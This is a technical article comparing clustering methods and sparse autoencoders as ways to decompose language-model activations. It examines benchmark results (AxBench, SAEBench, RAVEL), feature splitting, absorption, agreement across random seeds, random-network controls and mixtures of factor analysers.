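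High explained variance for k-means does not show that the activation vectors form clusters. It does show that they are far from evenly spread. If the 512 dimensions were independent and normally distributed with equal variance, no set of 16,384 centroids could explain more than

$$1 - 2^{-2 \times 14/512} \approx 3.7\%$$

of the variance, by a standard result in information theory. (The 14 is the number of bits needed to name one of 16,384 centroids.) But the activation vectors could be concentrated along a few directions rather than in clusters. Suppose that nearly all the variance lies along one direction, with values spread evenly from one end to the other. Cutting this range into 16 equal segments explains 1 − 1/16², or 99.6%, of the variance along it, although the data have no clusters at all.

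An autoencoder's high explained variance is also weak evidence that the network builds its activations from sparse features, because a dictionary of thousands of vectors can reconstruct many kinds of data well.

### The length of the description

Comparing dictionaries of equal size hides a large difference in how much each method can say about a token. Naming one of 16,384 clusters takes log₂ 16,384 = 14 bits. Naming 50 active latents out of 16,384 takes

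$$\log_2 \binom{16{,}384}{50} \approx 486 \text{ bits}$$

The 486 bits don't include the coefficients, which would add another 400 bits if each were stored with 8. The 486 bits are an upper limit, since an efficient code would use fewer bits for common combinations of latents. The 14 bits are also an upper limit if some clusters are more common than others. Still, a partition would need about 10¹⁴⁶ clusters to distinguish as many cases as there are sets of 50 latents.

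The GPT-2 results look different when measured this way. The table assumes that the autoencoders also had 3,072 latents.

| Description of one token | Bits to name the vectors used | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3,072 centroids | 12 | about 87% |
| 4 of 3,072 latents | 42, plus coefficients | about the same |
| 32 of 3,072 latents | 253, plus coefficients | about 95% |

Clustering would be the better choice if the only goal were to reconstruct activation vectors from very short descriptions. The autoencoder explains 8 percentage points more of the variance, but its descriptions are roughly 240 bits longer. A longer description should be more accurate, so the higher explained variance alone doesn't show that sparse features describe the network better.

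However, the variance that a cluster leaves unexplained may contain the features interpretability researchers are looking for. In the earlier example of colour words, sorting by colour explained 68% of the variance without recording language or grammatical role. On the other hand, to understand a token, a person has to read only one label with clusters, but 50 with the autoencoder.

### Do the groups look coherent?

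The experiment that clustered activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also tested whether each cluster has a recognisable theme. In each of 500 trials, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) compared two sets of 20 short texts, with one token marked in each text. The marked tokens all came from the same cluster in one set, and each came from a different cluster in the other. The model had to pick the single-cluster set, so guessing would score 50%.

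The judge was correct about 97% of the time for clusters, and almost as often with 64 clusters as with 2,048. In the same test on an autoencoder with 65,536 latents, it was correct about 79% of the time. If the judge guessed whenever it could not see a theme, it saw one in about 94% of the clusters and 58% of the latents. The gap is too large to be explained by chance with 500 trials.

The choice of examples might explain the result. The test used the 20 tokens closest to each centroid and the 20 tokens that activated each latent most strongly. With 64 clusters, each cluster had about 161,000 tokens, so its examples were the closest 0.01%. Each latent activated on only about 39 tokens, so its examples included roughly half of them. Weak activations of latents are often hard to interpret, so they may have confused the judge.

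Matching the selection for the 64 clusters would take about 4,000 times as many activations per latent. Drawing the examples at random from everything in the cluster and everything that activates the latent would require fewer activations, but broad groups would still score well. Twenty nouns are easy to tell from a mixture of words, and a cluster that contains only the word "in" is easier still. A coherent group can also score well when many tokens with the same property are in other clusters, because the test doesn't count them.

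### Detecting named concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether a method can detect a given concept in a text. It is the source of the earlier finding that four simple methods detected concepts better than an autoencoder. Its 500 concepts, such as "references to debugging processes and tools", come from automatic descriptions of latents in Gemma Scope autoencoders. Language models wrote texts with and without each concept. Some of the test texts without the concept are deliberately hard because they use a related word in another sense. Each concept has 144 training texts and about 72 test texts.

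A detector gives each text a score, and the benchmark reports the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Ties count as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

The benchmark chooses an autoencoder latent in two ways. The first takes the latent whose description supplied the concept. The second, SAE-A, ignores the descriptions and picks the latent that best separates the training texts. Rumbelow used SAE-A's procedure to pick a region from an Exemplar Partitioning dictionary. Each text's score was the highest cosine similarity between any of its tokens' activation vectors, with the overall mean subtracted, and the region's mean or exemplar. The table gives results for layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B-it.

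| Detector | Use of the labelled texts | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and steer) | to train a direction | 0.965 |
| Difference-in-means | to compute a direction | 0.946 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, mean of one of 5,796 regions | to pick a region | 0.937 |
| Word counts, without the network | to train a classifier | 0.931 |
| Autoencoder, best of about 16,000 latents (SAE-A) | to pick a latent | 0.911 |
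| Exemplar Partitioning, exemplar of one of 5,796 regions | to pick a region | 0.832 |
| Autoencoder, latent with the matching description | none | 0.755 |

The same dictionary scores 0.755 or 0.911 depending on how its latents are chosen. Wu and colleagues blame the autoencoder's weak results partly on the automatic descriptions. The fair comparison for Exemplar Partitioning is therefore with 0.911, which it beats by 0.026.

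That lead depends on using region means. The means scored above 0.911 at four of the five dictionary sizes, and the exemplars at only one, with 0.914 for 18,674 regions. The 0.937 score is the best of these ten results on the test texts, so it is probably slightly too high.

The autoencoder had two further disadvantages. It was trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, but the test used the instruction-tuned version. It also has an activation threshold, so all texts that don't activate a latent are tied at zero. Suppose a latent is active on 80% of texts with the concept and 5% of texts without it, and active texts with the concept always score highest. The AUROC is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95 × ½ = 0.895. If the values below the threshold could rank 90% of the tied pairs correctly, the AUROC would rise to 0.971. Cosine similarity has no such threshold, so this difference alone could explain the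 lead. A closer comparison would score texts by their cosine similarity to the autoencoder's own dictionary vectors.

The benchmark may be too easy to show which method is better. Word counts reached 0.931 without using the network, so most of the concepts can be detected from vocabulary alone. Wu and colleagues also note that the concept descriptions tend to be about single tokens rather than abstract ideas. Clusters of token activations should do well on such concepts.

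### Cluster means used as directions

The main limitation of this result is that it doesn't test whether non-overlapping regions are a good description. The score uses the similarity between a token and a region's mean, even when the token is outside that region. One token can be close to many means, so the text can score highly for many regions at once. Exemplar Partitioning uses a partition to build its dictionary, but this test uses the dictionary as 5,796 overlapping directions.

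The earlier example of colour words, with features of length 3 for colour, 2 for language and 1 for grammatical role, shows how much this matters. Take the region for "red, French, noun" from the partition with 200 regions. After subtracting the overall mean, the cosine similarity between any word and this region's centroid is

$$\frac{a + b + c}{11.9}$$

where a is 8.1 for red words and −0.9 for others, b is 3 for French words and −1 for others, and c is 0.8 for nouns and −0.2 for others. Every red word has a similarity of at least 0.58, and no other word exceeds 0.24, so the centroid detects red perfectly. For French it makes some mistakes. A red English noun has a similarity of 0.66, but a green French verb has only 0.16.

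We can compare two detectors that use the same region. One scores a word by its similarity to the region's centroid, and the other scores it 1 if it belongs to the region and 0 otherwise.

| Concept to detect | AUROC, similarity to the centroid | AUROC, membership in the region |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| French | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Noun | 0.76 | 0.51 |

Membership is nearly useless because the region contains only 5% of red words, 2% of French words and 2.5% of nouns. The centroid's direction still detects French with an AUROC of 0.91. A partition can therefore score above 0.9 on AxBench even if it has no region for the concept. With ten regions sorted by colour, membership would detect red perfectly but give no information about French or nouns.

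A region could reach 0.937 by membership alone only if it contained a token from about 92% of the texts with the concept and from fewer than 5% of the others. This may be possible for concepts tied to a single word, but the reported score is not evidence of it.

Region means work well as directions because they resemble difference-in-means, the supervised method that scored 0.946, except that clustering has to find the group without labels. If nearly all of a region's members share a concept that is rare elsewhere, the region's mean, measured from the overall mean, points in much the same direction as the difference-in-means vector for that concept. Features that vary independently within the region cancel out in the average.

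Exemplars did worse than means at every dictionary size, probably because an exemplar is a single activation vector, so nothing cancels out as it can in an average. The gap ranged from 0.016 to 0.105, with no clear trend across dictionary sizes.

Cluster directions and latents also seem to respond to different tokens. Rumbelow collected up to 100 top tokens for each region's direction in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and for each of about 16,000 Gemma Scope latents. With 203 regions, about one in five region directions shared more than half of their top tokens with some latent. With 20,295 regions, only 11% of region directions had a match that close, and only 6.7% of latents had one among the region directions. This doesn't show that either method misses concepts, because two dictionaries could cover the same concept with different combinations of directions.

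A direction that detects a concept well may not be good for controlling the model. AxBench also tests steering, in which a researcher adds a direction to the activation vectors to make the model write about a concept. A judge rates how well the response includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, and these ratings combine into a score from 0 to 2. Averaged across two layers in each of two Gemma models, difference-in-means scored 0.239 and the autoencoder 0.165, both far below the 0.894 for prompting the model. The SAE-A latents were much better detectors than the latents with matching descriptions, but scored 0.157 on steering, slightly below the 0.165 for those latents.

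The lead of difference-in-means suggests that averages can provide useful steering directions, but it provides little evidence about groups found without labels. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the benchmark's conclusion and argues that autoencoders can beat simple baselines at steering.

### When each token has only one region

The effects of non-overlap show up only when each token is described solely by the region it belongs to. Rumbelow tested this with SAEBench, mostly using a dictionary of 203 regions for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

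In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) collected eight measures of sparse autoencoders because accurate reconstruction does not guarantee useful latents. They trained over 200 autoencoders of seven types. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn coarse and fine features in nested dictionaries, reconstructed activations slightly less well than the best types but were often better at separating concepts. Several of the measures can also be applied to a partition by treating each region as a latent, with only one active at a time.

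The one-region code's reconstructions explained only about half the variance in the activations, even with a free coefficient. When the reconstructions replaced the original activations, the model kept 46–52% of the layer's contribution to prediction, which is low for a measure whose baseline sets the activations to zero.

Another SAEBench test, sparse probing, trains a classifier to predict a property of a text, such as its topic or sentiment. The classifier may use only the few latents whose average values differ most between texts with and without the property. For the one-region code, each region's average value is the share of the text's tokens that fall in that region.

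| Classifier's input | One region per token (203 regions) | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| Best single number | 0.64–0.65 | 0.65 |
| Best five numbers | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| All numbers | 0.77–0.79 | 0.96 |

With a single number, the regions were no better than individual units. Karvonen and colleagues report a similar baseline of 0.65 for this layer, and all their autoencoders were significantly better. Increasing the number of regions to 5,129 raised the score only to 0.66. On this measure, autoencoders did better than hard regions on the same layer of the same model.

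The regions do better when the classifier uses all the numbers. With 203 regions, it reached 82% of its accuracy on raw activations, and with 20,295 regions it reached 90.5%. But these percentages include accuracy that guessing would achieve, which is 0.5 if half of the texts in each task have the property. In that case, the regions preserve only about 62% and 80% of the improvement over guessing. The test also understates the disadvantage of non-overlap, because a text's many tokens can be spread over many regions even though each token has only one.

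### Changing one attribute at a time

RAVEL, a test included in SAEBench, shows the drawback more clearly. It checks whether a researcher can change one fact about something in the model's answers without changing others. For example, the researcher might try to change the country the model gives for Paris to Japan while keeping the language as French. The test encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", learns which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris, and puts the modified activation vector back into the model. The final score is the average of a cause score, which measures whether the target attribute changed, and an isolation score, which measures whether the other attributes stayed the same.

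If each token has a single region, a researcher can copy very little from one token to another. When Paris and Tokyo are in different regions, the researcher can keep or remove Paris's region and add or omit Tokyo's. That allows only four activation vectors: Paris, Tokyo, their sum and the overall mean. None of them combines Tokyo's country with Paris's language, though the model may happen to respond as if one did. With overlapping features, the researcher could copy a latent for the country and leave the one for the language unchanged.

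The results match this argument. The code with 203 regions scored 0.05–0.06 on cause and 0.49–0.53 on isolation, for an overall score of 0.28–0.29. Leaving the activation vector unchanged would presumably score about 0 on cause and 1 on isolation, or 0.5 overall. The code therefore did worse than no intervention, probably because its poor reconstruction damaged the other attributes as well.

For comparison, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a RAVEL score of about 0.72 for autoencoders on the same layer, with about 0.70 on cause and 0.74 on isolation. The comparison is rough because these autoencoders used whitened activations, which are rescaled so that every direction has equal variance.

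The autoencoders in SAEBench also did better on RAVEL when more latents were active, with the best results above an L0 of 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a very sparse code forces several concepts into the same latent. Non-overlapping clusters are the sparsest case, with an L0 of 1.

The comparison is harsher on the partition than it needs to be, because a dictionary of 203 regions is small. The autoencoders in SAEBench have between about 4,000 and 65,000 latents, and k-means explained far more than half the variance on Pythia with dictionaries of 4,000 or more centroids. A larger partition should therefore damage the other attributes less and score higher on isolation. It would not make it possible to change one attribute at a time, because each city would still have only one region to copy.

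## Do the features come from the network or from the method?

A decomposition can reconstruct activations and detect concepts without describing anything the network uses. One way to check is to change something that should make no difference, such as the size of the dictionary, the random starting weights or the order of the data. If the features come from the network, most of them should reappear. Another is to replace the trained network with an untrained one, in which case most of the features should disappear. Researchers have mostly run these checks on sparse autoencoders.

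### Splitting and combining

Feature splitting occurs when a single latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one. For example, the three base64 latents that Bricken and colleagues found correspond to one general base64 latent in a smaller dictionary. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask mention another case in GPT-2 Small. A dictionary with 768 latents had one for weekdays, while a dictionary with 49,152 had separate latents for individual days. The direction of the weekday latent was close to the mean of the directions of the individual-day latents.

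A small example shows why the sparsity objective favors splitting. Suppose digits in base64 text have the activation vector (1, 0.5) and letters have (1, −0.5). A single base64 latent pointing along (1, 0) leaves a squared error of 0.25 on every such token. Adding latents for the differences, (0, 1) and (0, −1), would remove the error, but each token would need two latents, with coefficients that sum to 1.5. Two latents that point along the activation vectors themselves also remove the error, and each token needs only one, with a coefficient of about 1.12. An autoencoder with enough latents will therefore tend to learn the specific ones, even if the network treats base64 as a single property.

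Sparsity also favours latents for combinations of features, even when the features are independent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with a latent for each of the nine combinations needs only one active latent per coloured shape instead of two, but it has no latent for "blue" or "square".

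### Moving latents between dictionaries

A larger dictionary could also contain features that the smaller one missed altogether. To distinguish these from split features, Bussmann and Leask moved latents from one autoencoder into another, which they call stitching. Their two autoencoders had 768 and 1,536 latents, and both were trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. For each latent in the larger dictionary, they found the highest cosine similarity between its dictionary vector and any in the smaller one. They called the latent "novel" if this similarity was at most 0.7 and a "reconstruction" latent otherwise. They then added each latent to the smaller autoencoder on its own and measured the change in reconstruction error.

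| Latents from the larger dictionary | Number | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Most reconstruction latents raised the error because adding them duplicated information the smaller autoencoder already represented. When the researchers instead replaced the smaller autoencoder's corresponding latents with them, L0 generally fell. The post's summary gives the share of novel latents as about 35%, but the counts in the post give 43%. The researchers also chose the cut-off of 0.7 after looking at the data, and Leask and colleagues used 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries.

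Adding a latent also increases the number that are active, which tends to lower the error anyway. For example, a combined dictionary of 10,485 latents, built by adding novel latents from dictionaries of several sizes, had an L0 (the average number of active latents) of 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of 12,288. The drop in error is therefore weaker evidence that the smaller dictionary had missed something.

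A comparison of the two original autoencoders avoids this problem. The larger one had a latent for "make sure", and no dictionary vector in the smaller one had a cosine similarity above about 0.35 with it. When this latent was active, the larger autoencoder's error was 0.29 higher than on other inputs, while the smaller one's was 0.59 higher. The pattern was similar on average across all 657 novel latents, so the smaller dictionary seems to lack some features.

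Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, which suggests that they were combinations of them. Leask and colleagues tested this by training a second autoencoder, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 dictionary vectors of a large autoencoder. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each vector. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

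The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary vectors, so the large latents are not simply sums of these parts. Like any sparse autoencoder, it is also trained to favor sparse descriptions, and a network could have a dedicated feature for Einstein whose direction happens to lie close to those for "scientist" and "Germany". The evidence better supports the study's more modest conclusion that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose the size to suit the task.

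### Absorption

When a feature splits, someone who wants the general concept can often recombine the pieces. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a failure that is harder to notice. A latent appears to track a general concept but doesn't activate on some of its cases, where a more specific latent activates instead.

Suppose a network represents the features "starts with S" and "the word *short*" with orthogonal unit vectors p and q, so its activation vector for "short" is p + q. A dictionary with one latent per feature reconstructs this vector using two latents, whose coefficients add up to 2. If the second latent instead points along p + q, it can reconstruct the vector alone, with a coefficient of √2. The "starts with S" latent then has to stay off for "short", because the second latent already includes p. The reconstruction is still perfect and the description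 is sparser, but the first latent now represents "starts with S, except for *short*".

Absorption works because the specific feature, q, never occurs without the general one, p. If q often occurred alone, a latent along p + q would reconstruct it badly. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four features at right angles in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four were independent, an autoencoder with four latents recovered them perfectly. When feature 1 could occur only with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 switched off whenever feature 1 was active, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of both. By the same arithmetic as before, absorption lowers the average L1 penalty for these two features from 0.30 to about 0.27.

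In a Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, one latent detects words that start with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it is inactive on the word "short". A latent for variants of "short" is active instead. Its dictionary vector has only a small component along the "starts with S" direction found with a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labelled activations). But it activates about five times as strongly as the "starts with S" latent, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Switching off the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but had no significant effect after the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from it.

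The network therefore contained and used the information that "short" starts with S. The gap in the "starts with S" latent came from the autoencoder.

Chanin and colleagues measured how common such gaps are by looking for words on which the probe was right, no latent for the letter was active, and a single other latent with a component along the probe's direction had by far the largest effect on spelling. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Making the dictionary less sparse did not solve the problem, because the latents then became active on too many wrong words. The count is probably too low, since it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent is only weakened. However, all the evidence from language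 models concerns first letters, where a general feature covers thousands of specific words.

### Different random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the output of the same feed-forward layer in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

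Because latents have no fixed order, the researchers paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity. They did this once with encoder vectors and once with dictionary vectors. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, 30% were shared.

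Across nine runs on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. Some latents must recur much more reliably than others, because if every latent had an independent 42% chance of recurring in another run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight. This rules out the explanation that the network has more features than the dictionary can hold and each run finds a random selection, with every feature equally likely to be found. The latents that never recur could be products of the method, or real features from a very large pool, each with little chance of being found.

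Many of the latents without a partner were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automatic test. Its best match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Latents that recurred in more runs had higher scores on average, but some latents with high scores did not recur.

Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced agreement, while longer training increased it. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones, which may help explain why earlier studies of GPT-2 found over 90% of latents in common. Those studies also used smaller dictionaries.

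Autoencoders also have more latents in common when they are trained on more data, according to Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matched latents rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with 5 million tokens, so an autoencoder can reproduce a layer's activity almost as well as another while using mostly different latents.

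Ghosh and colleagues also prove that training on a fixed fraction of the data eventually gives the same dictionary as training on all of it. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that the loss has only one best dictionary and that training finds it. Paulo and Belrose attribute their results to a failure of the second condition, because the loss has many local optima where training can get stuck. Nelson and colleagues' attempt to make runs agree, described earlier, addresses both conditions.

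The disagreement between runs may matter less than one would think from the percentages. Ghosh and colleagues cite Gerasimov and others, who found that the latents that vary between seeds contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and lie in small subspaces that do recur. If so, different runs recover the same subspaces but with different axes. The subspaces would then come from the network, while the individual latents, which researchers label and interpret, would come from the method.

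### A transformer that has learned nothing

If an interpretability score measures what a network has learned, it should fall when the network's weights are random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

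- the trained model
- the model at the start of training
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) left in place
- a control in which the trained model receives a new random vector for every token, so that the same word looks different each time it occurs

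The researchers sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. For each latent, the language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description based on texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activated the latent. The researchers scored these judgments by AUROC.

For the largest model, the curves for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was close to guessing. Explained variance was also more similar between the trained and random networks than between either and the control. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' finding that interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. A tenfold increase in training data did not change the pattern in the models where this was tried. On Pythia-1B, even a tiny autoencoder with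 poor reconstruction received similar interpretability scores.

The control suggests that random networks do so well because they still turn the same token into similar activation vectors each time. An autoencoder can therefore learn a latent for that token, and such a latent is easy to describe. In one random network, a latent responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the name of a lighting company, whereas a latent from the trained model responded to phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, where latents with a wide spread tended to have worse descriptions. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well.

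Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that an autoencoder has found learned computations, and they recommend random networks as a routine baseline. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. Even in random networks, the latents correctly describe which token is present. Interventions provide better evidence of learned computations because they test what the network does with a latent. Activating Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent made the model write Arabic, which a network with random weights could not do.

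### The same tests on clusters

Clusters also depend on arbitrary choices, such as the order of the data in Exemplar Partitioning. To measure the effect of order, Rumbelow built five dictionaries at each of three thresholds, using the same data in different orders. She used the Hungarian algorithm to pair regions from different dictionaries by the cosine similarity between their means. A region's stability is its average similarity to its partners in the other four dictionaries.

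She also looked for a way to predict stability from a single dictionary. If a region has n members, each scaled to length 1, and their average has length c, the statistic is

$$D = \log_{10}(n\,c^2)$$

The value of c is 1 if all members point the same way and falls as they spread out. A region mean should be stable if it averages many vectors that point in similar directions. A loose region with 1,000 members and a c of 0.5 has a D of 2.4, while a tight one with five members and a c of 0.9 has a D of 0.6.

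The rank correlation between D and stability was about 0.68 at all three thresholds. Most of this comes from the number of members, which alone had a correlation of 0.62 to 0.65 with stability. The table compares the regions in the top and bottom fifths by D.

| Average number of regions | Stability, lowest fifth by D | Stability, highest fifth by D |
|---|---|---|
| 4,934 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 1,237 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
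| 303 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

These figures can't be compared directly with the 42% for autoencoders, because Rumbelow reports an average similarity, whereas Paulo and Belrose report the share of latents above a cut-off. An average of 0.81 could mean that every region has a similarity of 0.81 and passes a cut-off of 0.7, or that half have a similarity of 1 and half 0.62, so only half pass. An autoencoder latent must also match on two vectors, whereas a region must match only on its mean. The autoencoders had many more latents than the partitions had regions, and agreement falls as dictionaries grow. The experiments also used different models, and Rumbelow varied the order of the data while Paulo and Belrose varied the starting weights.

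Stable means do not show that the activations form real clusters either. Suppose that activation vectors are spread evenly around a circle, and two partitions each cut it into 36 equal arcs, starting at different points. The mean of each arc in one partition is within 5 degrees of the mean of an arc in the other, which gives a cosine similarity of at least 0.996, even though the boundaries are arbitrary. Running the method on artificial data with no clusters would show how much similarity to expect by chance, but Rumbelow does not report such a test.

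A partition necessarily produces splitting and a form of absorption. For example, if "short" has its own region, it cannot also belong to a region for words that start with S. Rumbelow did not measure how often this happens or try to stitch together partitions of different sizes. The general concept might still be detectable from similarity to a region's mean, as in the example of colour words.

Her study also lacks the random-transformer control, which could be especially informative for clusters. Clusters from a random network would probably also group occurrences of the same word, so they might do well in the earlier test of whether a judge could recognise clusters.

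The nearest substitute is a comparison of models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests and refuse harmful ones. Rumbelow built regions from 1,176 harmful and 1,176 benign prompts, then measured the share of harmful prompts that were in regions with no benign ones. In the original Gemma-2-2B, this share was between 2% and 23%, depending on the layer. After tuning, it reached 99% at the best layer. The tuned model had more regions at that layer, which makes a high share easier to reach, but a large difference remained between layers with similar numbers of regions (23% with 49 regions before tuning, 54% with 57 after). K-means on word counts, with about as many clusters as the tuned model had regions at its best layer, reached only 27%.

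The text and the method were the same before and after tuning, so the change in the regions must come from the network. It is less certain that the regions represent harmfulness, because the harmful and benign prompts came from different collections and may differ in style in ways that word counts miss.

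## Can regions and overlapping features be combined?

A partition loses the features that vary within a region, and a sparse autoencoder can split one feature across many latents. Several methods are designed to avoid both problems. Some give each region a few directions, some replace each dictionary vector with a subspace, and others group the latents of a trained autoencoder.

### A mixture of factor analysers

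K-means with local PCA, described earlier, finds the regions first and their directions afterwards. A mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model from the 1990s, fits both together. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied it to language models. Within region k, the model describes an activation vector as

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon$$

Here μₖ is the region's centroid and the columns of Wₖ are its local directions. The list z has one coefficient per direction, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so negative coefficients are as common as positive ones. The last term is independent noise on each unit. The activation vectors of a region therefore form a cloud that is stretched along the local directions, and the density of the whole layer is a weighted sum of K such clouds:

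$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k,\; W_k W_k^\top + \Psi)$$

The weight πₖ is the expected share of activation vectors in region k. The diagonal matrix Ψ contains each unit's noise variance and is the same for all regions.

Training starts from k-means centroids and random directions. Gradient descent then adjusts the centroids, directions, weights and noise to maximize the probability of the training data. Shafran and colleagues trained 12 mixtures on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten directions per region. They trained each mixture on 100 million activation vectors.

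### Decomposing one activation vector

To decompose an activation vector x, the method first computes the probability that x came from each region, called the region's responsibility:

$$r_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, C_j)}, \qquad C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi$$

It then estimates the local coefficients and adds up the regions' reconstructions, weighted by responsibility:

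$$\hat{z}_k = (I + W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} W_k)^{-1} W_k^\top \Psi^{-1}(x - \mu_k), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_k r_k(x)\,(\mu_k + W_k \hat{z}_k)$$

For example, suppose a layer has two units and two equally common regions, with centroids (4,0) and (0,4). Each region has one local direction, (0,2), and a noise variance of 1 on both units. The activation vector (4,5) is closer to the second centroid, at a distance of 4.1 compared with 5. But it differs from the first centroid only along unit 2, where both regions vary a lot, so the responsibilities are 0.996 for the first region and 0.004 for the second. The coefficient in the first region is 2, so the reconstruction is (4,0) + 2(0,2) = (4,4), and the model treats the remaining (0,1) as noise.

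Membership is soft, and the responsibilities represent uncertainty about which region produced the activation vector. They always sum to 1, so two regions can't both be fully active. Only directions inside the same region can co-activate.

In the earlier example of colour words, a partition needed 200 regions and an additive dictionary needed 19 vectors. A mixture could use ten regions, one per colour. Within a region, the four languages differ along three directions and the five roles along four, so one centroid and seven directions per region are enough, for a total of 80 vectors. However, the mixture would store the difference between French and English ten times, with nothing to identify the ten copies as the same difference.

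The individual directions are not unique either. Rotating the columns of Wₖ among themselves leaves the density unchanged, so the data determine the subspace the columns span but not the axes within it.

### What the regions and directions contain

Some regions were narrow, such as one for the token "National", and others covered broad themes such as film genres. With more regions, Gemma's became mostly narrow, while most of Llama's stayed broad even when there were 32,000. Moving an activation vector towards the centroid of the film region made words such as "thriller", "sitcom" and "romance" more likely. Adding one of the region's local directions favoured fantasy and adventure, adding another favoured television, and adding a third favoured spies and detectives.

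A theme can also extend over several regions. For each of 670 regions, a language model judged whether the three regions with the nearest centroids shared its theme. At least one did for 61% of the regions, and all three did for 20%. One such neighbourhood contained separate regions for different emotions. Shafran and colleagues do not report how often randomly chosen regions share a theme, so it is hard to say how unusual these figures are.

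Since the sign of a local direction is arbitrary, they labelled its two ends separately. They collected the 12 contexts with the highest coefficients and the 12 with the lowest, and asked a language model whether each set had a pattern of meaning or of form. The model nearly always found one, as did the people who checked it, although those people agreed with each other only weakly (κ = 0.29). This doesn't show that the two ends are opposites, and they could be as unrelated as the two sides of most signed latents in the study by Wieciech and colleagues.

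### Reconstruction

Adding ten directions to each region lowered the squared error by about a quarter to a third compared with k-means using the same number of centroids. A mixture with 1,000 regions, which has about 11,000 vectors in total, matched or beat k-means with 32,000 centroids on all four layers.

The paper states that sparse autoencoders reconstructed better in every setting, but its table has exceptions. On layer 18 of Gemma, the largest mixture had an error of 4.48 and the autoencoder 4.60. On layer 8 of Llama, even k-means with 1,000 centroids had less than a third of the autoencoder's error, a gap large enough to suggest that the autoencoder's inputs may have been scaled incorrectly. On the other two layers, the autoencoder was clearly better than all three mixtures. The dictionaries also differed in size. The largest mixtures had about 350,000 vectors, and the autoencoder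 for Gemma had about 65,000.

### An interpretable share of 0.96

Shafran and colleagues also measured how much of a decomposition people can interpret. They added up the lengths of the interpretable terms in a reconstruction and divided by the total length of all terms. Over 50 activation vectors per method, the average share was 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for publicly available sparse autoencoders.

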